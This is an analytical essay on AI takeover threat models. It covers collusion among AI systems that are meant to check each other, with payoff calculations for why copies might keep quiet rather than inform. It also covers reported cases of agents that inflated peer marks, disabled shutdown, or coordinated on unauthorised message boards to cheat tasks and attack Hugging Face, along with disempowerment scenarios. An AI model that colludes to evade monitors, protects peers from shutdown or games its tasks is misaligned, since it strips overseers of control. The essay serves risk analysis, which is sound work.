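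The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligence wouldn't limit itself to the three methods that RAND's researchers thought of. This is a fair warning against treating the study as proof of safety, but no study could meet the objection, since nobody can list methods that people haven't thought of. Its stronger objection is that RAND assumed an AI would have to kill everyone while people were still in charge and fighting back. An AI that had already taken power could use any method and take as long as it liked. It would already control the key physical systems and have far less need to hide, so two of RAND's four requirements are mostly obstacles to taking power. An AI that overcame them could then cause extinction much more easily.

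### Ruling people instead of killing them

An AI that killed everyone before it became self-sufficient would not survive either. Cotra's and Timothy B. Lee's estimates of when AI will become self-sufficient differ by decades, but until then, an AI with any long-term goal has a strong reason to keep people alive.

Needing human workers would give AI systems a reason to keep people alive, but not to leave them in charge. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* counts humanity as defeated if AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The last two outcomes would leave a workforce. Every human government has depended on the labour of the people it rules, and most have still ruled badly.

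An AI that took power could leave most of the economy as it was. After a coup, power station staff usually go back to work, because they need the wages and their neighbours need the electricity. The same people could keep working for an AI, and many might not know they were doing so. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it needed. A company's AI might not have to steal, since it could spend the company's revenue.

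Relying on workers would also limit what an AI could do. Workers can strike, sabotage machines or switch them off, so the AI would have to keep them contented, frightened or ignorant. They would have real bargaining power, and perhaps a chance to reverse the takeover if they recognised it, but would lose that power as robots replaced them. An AI that took control early could direct the replacement and automate its own power supply and chip factories first.

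The need for workers would not protect everyone equally. Cotra guesses that AI systems would need tens of millions of workers today, less than 1% of humanity. Those workers depend on farmers, doctors, teachers and many others, so killing everyone else would probably wreck the industries the AI needed. But the AI might not care much about regions that contributed little to those industries. The protection also depends on the AI judging its needs correctly. An AI that overestimated what its robots could do could kill everyone and then break down a few months later for lack of spare parts.

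## Whether separate AI systems would act together

An AI that ran an army's planning or a company's research would rarely be the only AI there. Other systems would check its work, guard the network or advise the same officials, and any of them could warn people. A takeover therefore needs several AI systems to act together, or at least not report each other. How likely that is depends on how the systems are related.

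Copies of one model have had the same training and, given similar instructions, pursue similar goals, so they would hardly need an agreement to act together. Different models from one company, such as an old model that monitors a new one, share much of their training and may share some goals. Models from rival companies may share little except the public text they all learned from, and each could lose a great deal if the other gained power, so they would need something like a treaty. All three cases appear in *AI 2027*, where hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 work as one group, Agent-4 covers for its successor, and Agent-5 makes a deal with the Chinese model DeepCent-2.

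### Keeping quiet or informing

Suppose two AI systems check each other's work, and each has noticed that the other is misbehaving. Each can keep quiet or inform on the other. The table gives one system's payoff, in arbitrary units:

| | The other keeps quiet | The other informs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 3 | 0 |
| Inform | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the two systems choose independently, each does better by informing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the other keeps quiet, and 1 rather than 0 if the other informs. Both therefore inform and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept quiet.

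If the two systems are copies, one's choice is good evidence of what the other will do. Let p be the chance that the other makes the same choice. Keeping quiet is worth 3p on average, and informing is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Keeping quiet is better if 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, which requires p above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies with the same instructions and information would probably exceed that easily. Nobody has a good estimate of p for models from rival companies.

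Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Some say an agent should consider only what its choice will cause, and keeping quiet doesn't cause the copy to keep quiet. Others say it should also consider what its choice is evidence of, and keeping quiet is evidence that the copy will too. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues put questions like this to language models in 2024 and found that more capable models favoured the second view more. If that trend holds, better models will be more willing to cooperate with their copies without communicating.

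People can change the payoffs by rewarding informers. If each AI system got 4 even when both informed, informing would be worth 4p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − p. Keeping quiet would then be better only if p were above 5/4, which is impossible, so even perfect copies would do better by informing. This works only if the AI systems believe that people will give the reward.

Repeated dealings instead help the AI systems act together. Suppose each keeps quiet until the other informs, then never trusts it again. A system that informs gains 2 units once and loses 2 units in every later round. Keeping quiet is then at least as good as informing whenever the chance of another round is 50% or more, even if the systems' choices are unrelated.

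Making the same choice can also hurt a group. In the minority game, every player picks one of two options, and the players who picked the less popular one win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) describes a pilot with 11 agents, some running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest a weaker version, Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small edge, but two or three had none, and a group of six lost to the five Flash-Lite agents. If six copies all choose alike, they are always the majority. The results are rough because the pilot had at most three runs of each setup. But a takeover would also require copies to do different things at the right times, and similar copies would still need a plan or a way to communicate to do that.

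### What rivals have in common

Two AI systems with different plans for the world could still gain by working together against people. Suppose each values control of the future at 1, and values both its rival's victory and its own shutdown at 0. If people stay in charge and shut both systems down, each gets 0. If the systems defeat people together and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of 0.5. They would gain nothing from an alliance only if each disliked the other's victory as much as it wanted its own.

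But the same reasoning makes people a possible ally. To a misaligned AI, humanity is another party with different goals, and people might offer it better terms than a rival AI would. Anyone who argues that AI systems would ally with each other therefore has to explain why they would prefer each other to people.

*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives several reasons why such systems would side with each other against people. Superintelligent systems would reason in increasingly similar ways, so each could predict the others. They could build a joint successor that gave some weight to every party's goals, which people couldn't do because they don't know how to specify their own goals or check a machine's. They could also negotiate with each other far faster than with people, who would get fewer chances to make a counter-offer. The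 essay compares humanity to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other but talk constantly, and they end up dividing the tribe's land.

Weaker sides have sometimes fared better. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, confederacy kept much of its independence for about half a century by balancing between Britain and France, though it lost that leverage once Britain had won. People would also start with the chips and power stations, which would give them more to bargain with than most colonised peoples had. The essay is most convincing about speed, since two AI systems could exchange thousands of proposals between one human meeting and the next. Its claim that similar reasoning would help AI systems cooperate is the least convincing, because two perfect chess players could predict each other very well and still both try to win.

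Computer programs may be able to make binding agreements that people can't. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each contains the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". Both cooperate, even if they will meet only once, and neither can gain by changing its code, because the change would make the other defect. This works only if each can be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. Copies of the same AI model could satisfy the rule, at least in principle, but rival models would have to predict each other's behavior from billions of numbers that even their developers can't fully interpret.

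### The bargain between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries go to war when fighting does so much damage that both sides would usually do better to settle beforehand. His main answers were that each side has private information about its strength and reason to misrepresent it, and that neither can commit to keeping a settlement if the balance of power shifts.

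Suppose two AI systems are competing for control of the world, which each values at 100. The stronger would win a fight 70% of the time, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A fight is worth 60 on average to the stronger and 20 to the weaker, so both would prefer any split that gave the stronger between 60 and 80 to fighting. If the weaker one wrongly thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it will demand at least 50 while the stronger demands at least 60. Those demands add up to more than 100, so no split satisfies both.

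Even if the two systems agree about the odds, a deal could fail because the stronger one may be improving faster. If its chance of winning will be 95% in six months, it could then reopen the deal and demand at least 85, leaving the weaker system no more than 15. The weaker system would do better to fight now, which is worth 20 to it. A fast takeoff makes this problem worse, because the balance of power could change within weeks.

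In *AI 2027 response*, Gatlen considers the scenario's agreement implausible for similar reasons, citing the large imbalance of power and the friction of negotiating. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, and by the middle of that year Agent-5 is far beyond human geniuses in every field. It isn't obvious why Agent-5 would keep a promise to a rival it will soon be able to outwit completely.

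The solution in *AI 2027* is to gradually replace both systems with Consensus-1, which is bound to enforce the treaty. If each side has 100 units of computing power and has converted 30 of them to Consensus-1, a side that cheats would have 70 units left to fight the 30 it converted and all 100 of its rival's. Hiding a data center would also be risky, since the converted systems would search for it.

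The method works less well between unequal parties. If one side has 400 units and the other 100, then after 30% of systems have been replaced, the stronger side still has 280 units to fight against 220. It would have the larger force if it cheated at any point before it had replaced 37.5% of its systems. The weaker side could demand that the stronger one convert first, but the stronger side would have to agree.

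A more serious problem is verifying Consensus-1's goals. AI 2027 says that designing such a system is impossible today but will be easy once someone has solved the problem of giving a superintelligence chosen goals. Agent-5 would probably understand how to do this much better than DeepCent-2, and might build in a preference for itself that DeepCent-2 couldn't find. The Alignment Forum essay acknowledges the danger of sabotage but says superintelligences would probably overcome it, because countries sometimes manage to agree on treaties. Gatlen thinks the difficulty would appear even earlier, because Agent-4 might delay building Agent-5 for fear that it would not share Agent-4's goals. In the scenario, Agent-4 avoids this by working out how to align Agent-5 before handing over power.

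The two systems' 2028 agreement requires much less trust than their 2029 one. In 2028, each system frightens its own country's generals with stories of the other's weapons. Doing so makes each system more powerful whatever the other does, so they might well do it without an agreement. If the 2029 agreement failed, two misaligned systems would probably be in charge of hostile armies, which is not obviously safer for people.

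There may be more than two rivals. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to the scenario, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. Rivals this closely matched would find it harder to cheat during a gradual replacement. But more parties would have to agree, and each would have more chances to strike a separate deal, including with people.

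### Making AI systems check each other

Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed molecular assemblers, has made the best-known case that collusion is avoidable. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get trustworthy answers from untrusted AI systems by having them check one another. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his argument to cover systems that make and carry out plans. Some AI systems would compete to propose plans and others would look for flaws. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would each carry out part of it, and other systems would audit the work.

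Drexler thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar AI systems that can communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and know that all of this is true. It is also easier if it can succeed without every system taking part. Designers can reverse each of these conditions. They can use many varied systems with opposing tasks, limit which systems can communicate with each other, give each system one-off problems, and tell it little about the wider situation. They can also arrange things so that one honest critic is enough to expose the rest. Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to do much of this, since competing proposals and independent critics produce better work.

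Needing every system to join makes a plot much less likely to succeed. If 20 independent systems must all take part, and each does so with a probability of 0.95, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the plot can survive two refusals, the chance rises to about 92%. Copies that all see the same information make the same decision, so the chance with 20 copies is 95%, the same as with one. If the 20 systems are five copies each of four independent models, the chance is 0.95^4, or about 81%.

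Only the number of independent decisions matters, and companies have strong reasons to keep it low, because training a leading model is extremely expensive while copying it is nearly free. One reader of Drexler's argument doubted that a collection of smaller, varied systems could match a single large model, and pointed out that copies may have no reason to betray each other. Drexler agrees that a safe design may have to treat several copies as a single source of information. He would limit what information copies can share and use different models for jobs that ought to conflict, such as designing and testing.

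Yudkowsky replied that if 20 systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people can prevent it. Each system could estimate how the others think, then cooperate if they seemed likely enough to do the same. Drexler answered that nobody should dismiss a promising approach without something like a theorem, and that he claimed only that some designs prevent collusion. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what people could do with them that would stop stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use them to design and test defences before the stronger systems arrive.

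Drexler's argument holds up well as a claim about what is possible, because an example of a design that fails doesn't refute it. It is less reassuring about the designs companies will choose when they are in a hurry. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the assumption, which he doesn't establish, that as AI systems become smarter, their ability to trust each other will improve faster than their ability to deceive each other. He also warned that AI systems set to catch each other lying would have to think a great deal about deception. This is a real drawback of Drexler's approach, although any monitor that looks for lies has it.

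A paper in the journal PNAS Nexus goes further than Drexler. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, the paper proposes an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals and values, in which some counterbalance any system that becomes harmful. Different goals should make collusion less likely, but conflicts between the systems could still harm people.

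People already break up conspiracies by rewarding members who inform. Since 1993, the first member of an American price-fixing cartel to confess has been assured of escaping prosecution if it meets certain conditions. Applications for leniency then rose from about one a year to more than one a month. People have no comparable record of keeping promises to AI systems. An AI that informed on another copy of itself might reasonably expect people to shut down or retrain both, so any reward would have to include protection for the informer.

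### Experiments with today's models

AI sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran a simulated market in which two GPT-4 sellers set prices for 300 rounds. The sellers could see each other's past prices but couldn't talk, and nobody told them to collude. Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. In early 2026 the company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending business and told it to do whatever it took to make money. It persuaded its competitors to fix prices and steered them towards expensive suppliers.

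These sellers cheated customers to make profits their owners would have welcomed, whereas AI systems colluding in a takeover would be acting against their owners. The vending experiment is still relevant to whether rival systems would cooperate, because a model made a deal with its competitors on one matter and exploited them on another. A lasting alliance would require it to give up opportunities to exploit its partners.

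Models that reason more don't necessarily cooperate more, at least in the generation that included GPT-4o and o1. In 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had models play a game in which each player could keep 100 points or put them into a common pool. The game doubled the pool and divided it equally among the players. In a group of more than two, each player gained by keeping its points, but the group did best if everyone contributed. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while the reasoning model o1 contributed 20% of the time. However, players had no way to punish a selfish player later, and the threat of punishment is one of the main reasons for a selfish player to cooperate.

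A different set of experiments tests whether models protect other AI systems without being told to. In 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues had models mark another agent's work or manage its files, when doing the job properly would lead to that agent's shutdown. Some models inflated the marks, disabled the shutdown or saved the agent's files elsewhere. They did this more often when records showed that the other agent had been a good colleague.

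*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the tests on five models, with 50 runs of each combination of model, task and relationship. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not always its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, protection rates for the AI and the human did not differ significantly. With 50 runs on each side and rates near 50%, the margin of error on a difference is about 20 percentage points, so a moderate preference for AI could have gone undetected. Still, the result looks more like misplaced leniency towards colleagues than loyalty among AIs. In the Qwen3.5 family, protection was generally more common in smaller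 models than in larger ones, so it isn't clear that more capable models would do it more. A lenient monitor is dangerous whatever its reasons, but one that would also protect people is less likely to help other AIs act against them.

### From bad teamwork to unauthorised teamwork

Until recently, groups of AI agents were often bad at working together for long, and a conspiracy among agents with the same faults would soon have failed. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues studied seven systems for running teams of agents and identified 14 ways they failed. About a third of the failures came from agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, for example by withholding information a teammate needed or failing to ask when instructions were unclear.

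That evidence is now out of date for some kinds of work. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. This shows that very large teams of agents can divide up a difficult job and combine their work, which removes one reason to think that joint action by AI systems would collapse. But it is weak evidence that they would collude, because OpenAI gave the agents a common goal, wanted them to work together and benefited when they succeeded. No agent had to choose between its team and the people it worked for, and none had anything to gain by informing on the others.

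The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked together without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running several models. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in finding another way to get a passing mark. Some of them found an unauthorised message board, where the attack developed.

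The agents soon organised themselves, with one acting as coordinator and sending out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that METR examined, 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator. Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and the group developed rules about who owned a job and when to stop. METR concludes that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone.

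Some agents took risks for the group by volunteering for experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that these volunteers were often near the end of their runs or had seen forbidden answers, which they believed had already spoiled their chances. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In prisoner's dilemma terms, these agents had almost nothing to lose by cooperating, so their sacrifices are weaker evidence of loyalty, though they were just as useful to the group.

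Nearly all of Drexler's conditions for collusion were present. The agents were similar, had the same goal, interacted repeatedly and could collude without every agent taking part. The case therefore doesn't refute Drexler, whose design relies on several safeguards at once. But OpenAI had intended to prevent communication and failed, which shows that a leading company can believe its agents are isolated when they aren't.

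Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) describe another case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had timed research tasks and were supposed to read the internet but not write on it. In May and June they used an old, almost abandoned German-language wiki to ask each other for answers and pool their results. The researchers think this was a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They call the agents' behavior collusion because the agents gained an advantage on their tasks in a way their developers didn't intend.

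An agent gives up almost nothing by sharing an answer, and cheating on a test is a much smaller aim than taking power. Still, two separate incidents within a few months suggest that agents will cooperate without permission when they have similar tasks and can reach each other. But both groups of agents apparently came from the same company. Neither had to divide anything valuable with a competitor's models or trust them to keep a bargain, so the incidents make collusion among copies and related models much more plausible than an agreement like the one between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2.

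## Which of the assumptions a catastrophe needs

In 2018 Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual, and a year later he described how a gradual takeoff could still end in catastrophe. *What failure looks like* tells two connected stories, which he called "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang". Neither includes a sudden jump in ability, a rush to build robot factories or a treaty between rival machines. Christiano thought the usual picture, in which one malicious system takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong.

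### The whimper and the bang

The whimper scenario arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better, because we can't quickly measure whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we can achieve the two kinds of goal.

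People would delegate work to AI by giving it targets. Companies would ask it to raise profits, and police forces would ask it to reduce complaints. The results would be good at first. Later, the easiest way to improve the numbers would be to manipulate customers or hide police failures. People would notice and correct the targets for a while, but eventually the system would be too complicated for anyone to correct without AI, which would itself be pursuing measurable targets. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a day when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

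In Christiano's "bang" scenario, the catastrophe comes from AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such a system has reason to perform well because doing so gains it more influence. It would be useful and look harmless as long as people could replace it. Its incentives would change once the world relied on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover from many failures at once. Christiano expects the breakdown to begin during a war, cyberattack or other shock, when a few systems misbehave and the disruption leads others to do the same.

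The systems don't have to agree on anything for this to happen. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a similar process in riots. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, and each misbehaves once a certain number of others have. One needs no others, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 will then misbehave. But if the system that needs one other needed two instead, only the first would misbehave. The two groups would look almost the same beforehand, so one small, contained failure is weak evidence that a large one would also stop. Christiano has a related worry that people who fix every small failure promptly may never see a medium-sized one.

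He says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, and the "bang" in his story depends on it. The story also depends on military hardware more than it seems to. In the comments, Carl Shulman warned that readers would imagine a takeover without robot armies, when any effective army at that point would be robotic and people would lose because they couldn't fight back. Steckler's doubts about whether armed forces would give up control of their weapons therefore apply here too, although this story gives them decades to do it.

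### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues went further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describing a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. In *Position*, the version for the machine learning conference ICML, they argue that people would lose influence because machines would outcompete them in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. For example, a firm that kept its human managers would lose customers to competitors that replaced theirs with AI.

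Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to regain it in the others. People who earn no wages have less economic influence. A state that collects its taxes from AI companies and uses AI for security has less reason to listen to its citizens, who then can't use politics to regain their economic position. Culture could also drift, since AI would write much of what people read and watch, and that might include arguments for leaving everything to AI.

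David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." History supports this only partly. The Soviet Union needed educated workers and soldiers as much as its rivals did, but gave them very little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it grew rich on oil, which takes few workers to produce, and it stayed one. Good institutions can evidently outlast some of the pressures that created them, but nobody knows whether they could survive for generations if the state hardly needed anyone.

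Relying on AI is also different from being disempowered by it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and any realistic way to restore it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real chatbot use, counts taking a chatbot's advice as disempowering only if it distorts the person's beliefs, values or actions. Competition links these individual cases to the larger scenario, because teams of people and AI whose work had drifted away from human values could still outcompete others if they were cheaper or more capable.

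### Who would own everything?

Tom Davidson's rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, contain the best objections to the claim that everyone would lose power. If AI does all the work and earns nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among copies could push wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax them. Most people might end up with no power, but Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would, because they would have truthful AI advisers and be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

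His argument is strong as long as AI systems can't build up wealth of their own. Suppose they control 1% of all wealth and every investment earns 20% a year. If people spend half of their returns and the AI systems reinvest everything, the AI systems own more than half of all wealth after about 53 years. In a robot economy where investments double in a year, it takes 16 years. A tax on that wealth would prevent this, so the outcome depends on whether people would still vote for one. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors said human control would start to break down when AI systems gain rights.

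That author also doubted that ownership means much, since they had little idea what the companies they held shares in were doing. A critic replied that companies still mostly do what shareholders want, and asked for a concrete story in which AI systems end up with the stars while shareholders, taxpayers and corrupt politicians all get nothing. Davidson's notes attempt such a story, in which about twenty AI companies compete across several blocs of countries and slightly misaligned AI turns out to be very profitable. People adopt beliefs that excuse their use of it, such as that letting an AI pursue its own projects is a fine use of resources. Those who insist on honest AI become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

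He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, though. Millions of superintelligent systems would be working on alignment, and after a few years they should either have solved it or be sabotaging the work, and sabotage would make this a power-seeking scenario. His argument seems right if people ask for AI that tells them unwelcome truths. One commenter on the paper wasn't sure they would, and suggested that an AI that serves people's immediate wishes can't make them wiser than they want to be.

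Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that almost nobody in these scenarios fights back. Every feedback loop makes things worse rather than leading people to resist. He points to the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and so better able to organise. He also expects countries to differ, with the European Union, for instance, better placed to cushion job losses than the United States.

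This is a persuasive criticism of how the scenarios are written, but it is less reassuring as a forecast. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička grants that such revolts often had little lasting effect. A violent conflict over AI could also be the kind of shock that begins Christiano's bang. Differences between countries offer more hope, provided a country that keeps people in charge can still defend itself.

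### What speed changes

People mean several things by "takeoff." Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes a fast rise in AI ability from a rise that breaks with past trends, one that leaves a single group far ahead, and one driven by AI improving AI. He assumes none of these and still finds a serious risk, but he thinks they matter.

Fast capability gains turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two companies are three months apart. The leader's software is 19% more efficient if efficiency doubles every year, but eight times as efficient if it doubles every month. A misaligned system inside the leading company would have the same advantage over everyone else's defences.

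Speed also reduces the number of warnings and the time to test a remedy. If AI misbehaves while it is still weak, people can correct it and learn from what happened, as they could after the attack on Hugging Face. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would hopefully not continue regardless. Carlsmith thinks this is too optimistic. People may see a problem and not know how to solve it. A more capable system may behave well only because it can tell when it would get caught, so the warnings could stop while the danger grew. Some developers may also carry on despite the warnings, for profit or because a rival is close behind.

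Slow progress leaves time for more warnings, which help a great deal if people only need to learn that the danger is real, but much less if they already know and can't stop. Suppose each serious warning has a 20% chance of leading to a lasting remedy. The chance that the problem remains is then 80% after one warning and 11% after ten. Now suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that no warning would ever work, because competition is too strong or the technical problem too hard, and that otherwise each warning has a 40% chance of leading to a lasting remedy. The chance that the problem remains is still 80% after one warning, but about 50% after ten.

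Carlsmith uses climate change as an example of people continuing to do something they know is dangerous. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and mostly agreed about the problem by the 1980s, yet emissions kept growing. As counterexamples, he notes that accidents turned several countries away from nuclear power and that nobody clones people. Cloning was easy to give up because hardly anyone would have made money from it. AI is much more like fossil fuels in that respect, though an AI disaster might happen faster than climate change and be easier to trace to its cause.

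Slow progress also adds risk, because it gives people longer to become dependent on AI. Christiano expects AI to spread widely through the economy only if takeoff isn't too fast. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says the most likely danger he sees is a world where very few people understand the most important fields. A slow takeoff also leaves time to build robots. By Binder's figures, a robot economy could reach a billion robots about ten years after machines can do every job. A superintelligence that arrived after that might not need human workers, and so would have lost its best reason to keep people alive. If AI improves slowly, factories that multiply slowly may still be ready before a superintelligence arrives, so critics who argue that both will be slow can't assume that each point strengthens the other.

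On balance, slow progress probably makes a takeover less likely, because it gives people time to reduce their dependence on AI if they see a reason to, for example by keeping crews on warships. They could do little about an opponent that had become far more capable within a month. The benefit is smaller for gradual disempowerment, since that scenario already assumes that people have years to act and don't.

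### Five scenarios

The scenarios in the table depend on different assumptions. "Needed" means the outcome couldn't happen that way without the assumption, and "helpful" means the assumption makes the outcome more likely.

| Scenario | Rapid jump in ability | Fast physical expansion | Cooperation among AI systems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Needed | Irrelevant to the takeover, needed for the killing in 2030 | Needed between Agent-4 and its successor, helpful between rivals | Takeover, then extinction |
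| Cotra's hidden operation inside an AI company | Helpful | Irrelevant | Needed among copies and related models | Takeover |
| The bang in *What failure looks like* | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Takeover, possibly extinction |
| The whimper in *What failure looks like* | Helpful | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Loss of influence |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Helpful | Helpful | Irrelevant | Loss of influence |

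Of the five scenarios, only *AI 2027* requires a jump in capabilities. All five require AI that can do most important work, AI goals that differ at least somewhat from what people want, and people who keep handing things over to AI. Those conditions could still hold if all three disputed assumptions were false.

Ruling out a jump in capabilities would remove most of the reason to expect extinction soon. The scenarios that work without a jump take longer, and in the slowest two, people lose influence but survive. Estimates like Evan Hubinger's, which puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, depend on speed far more than a general worry about losing control does.

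### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith gave each step of his argument a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. All the steps would have to happen by 2070.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best people at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
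| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The first two premises looked more doubtful in 2021 than they do now that companies are competing to sell AI agents. Treating both as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9%.

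In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low". Soares and Eli Lifland both objected to how Carlsmith had divided up the problem. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland suggested asking how the world could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Splitting an outcome into a chain of required steps tends to make it look unlikely, whether the outcome is doom or survival. For example, if safety requires five independent things to go right, and each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is only 33%.

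### When multiplying misleads

If five steps are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. If instead the first has a 50% chance and each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is about 20%.

Steps become linked in this way when they have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that institutions come to rely on AI for nearly everything, and that each of the five steps has a 90% chance if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Each step on its own then has a 50% chance. But once the first has happened, the chance of the second is 82%, because the first is good evidence that institutions have come to rely on AI. The chance that all five happen is about 30%.

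Success at one step can also make the next less likely. If each step alarms people and cuts the chance of the next one to 30%, the total probability falls to 0.4%. So a critic who multiplies the probabilities as if the steps were independent may get a total that is far too low or far too high, depending on whether early success makes an AI stronger or its opponents more alert.

Yudkowsky calls one version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while betting markets put it at 75%. Yudkowsky, who calls the method "doomed", thinks people can't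 imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened. He says they also forget alternative routes and hesitate to call anything 95% likely, so a long enough list of steps makes any outcome look improbable.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of his chances of being revived after being frozen. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), saying that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and could see only one serious route to revival. Businesses routinely use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and it works much better than guessing the total. But they can count how many people get past each step, which nobody can do for an AI takeover. Kaufman also admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a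 75% chance of failure. This is a good example of the bias Yudkowsky described, though Kaufman had corrected it by the time he wrote a follow-up. Carlsmith tried to guard against the same bias by condensing his argument into three premises and again got about 5%, though he was already used to the longer version.

The opposite mistake is to find a story more believable because it is detailed. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made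 it easier to picture. *AI 2027*, with its committee votes and named models, could easily have the same effect on readers. Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, and Wei Dai worried in the comments on *What failure looks like* that readers would remember one vivid story and forget that it was one risk among many.

Someone who believes there are many routes to catastrophe can accept that each is improbable. Five independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 23% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that this reasoning can mislead as badly as multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of required steps. People are as reluctant to say 0.1% as to say 95%, so they may give unlikely routes too high a probability. A long enough list can then make almost anything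 look likely, since twenty independent routes at 5% each would give 64%.

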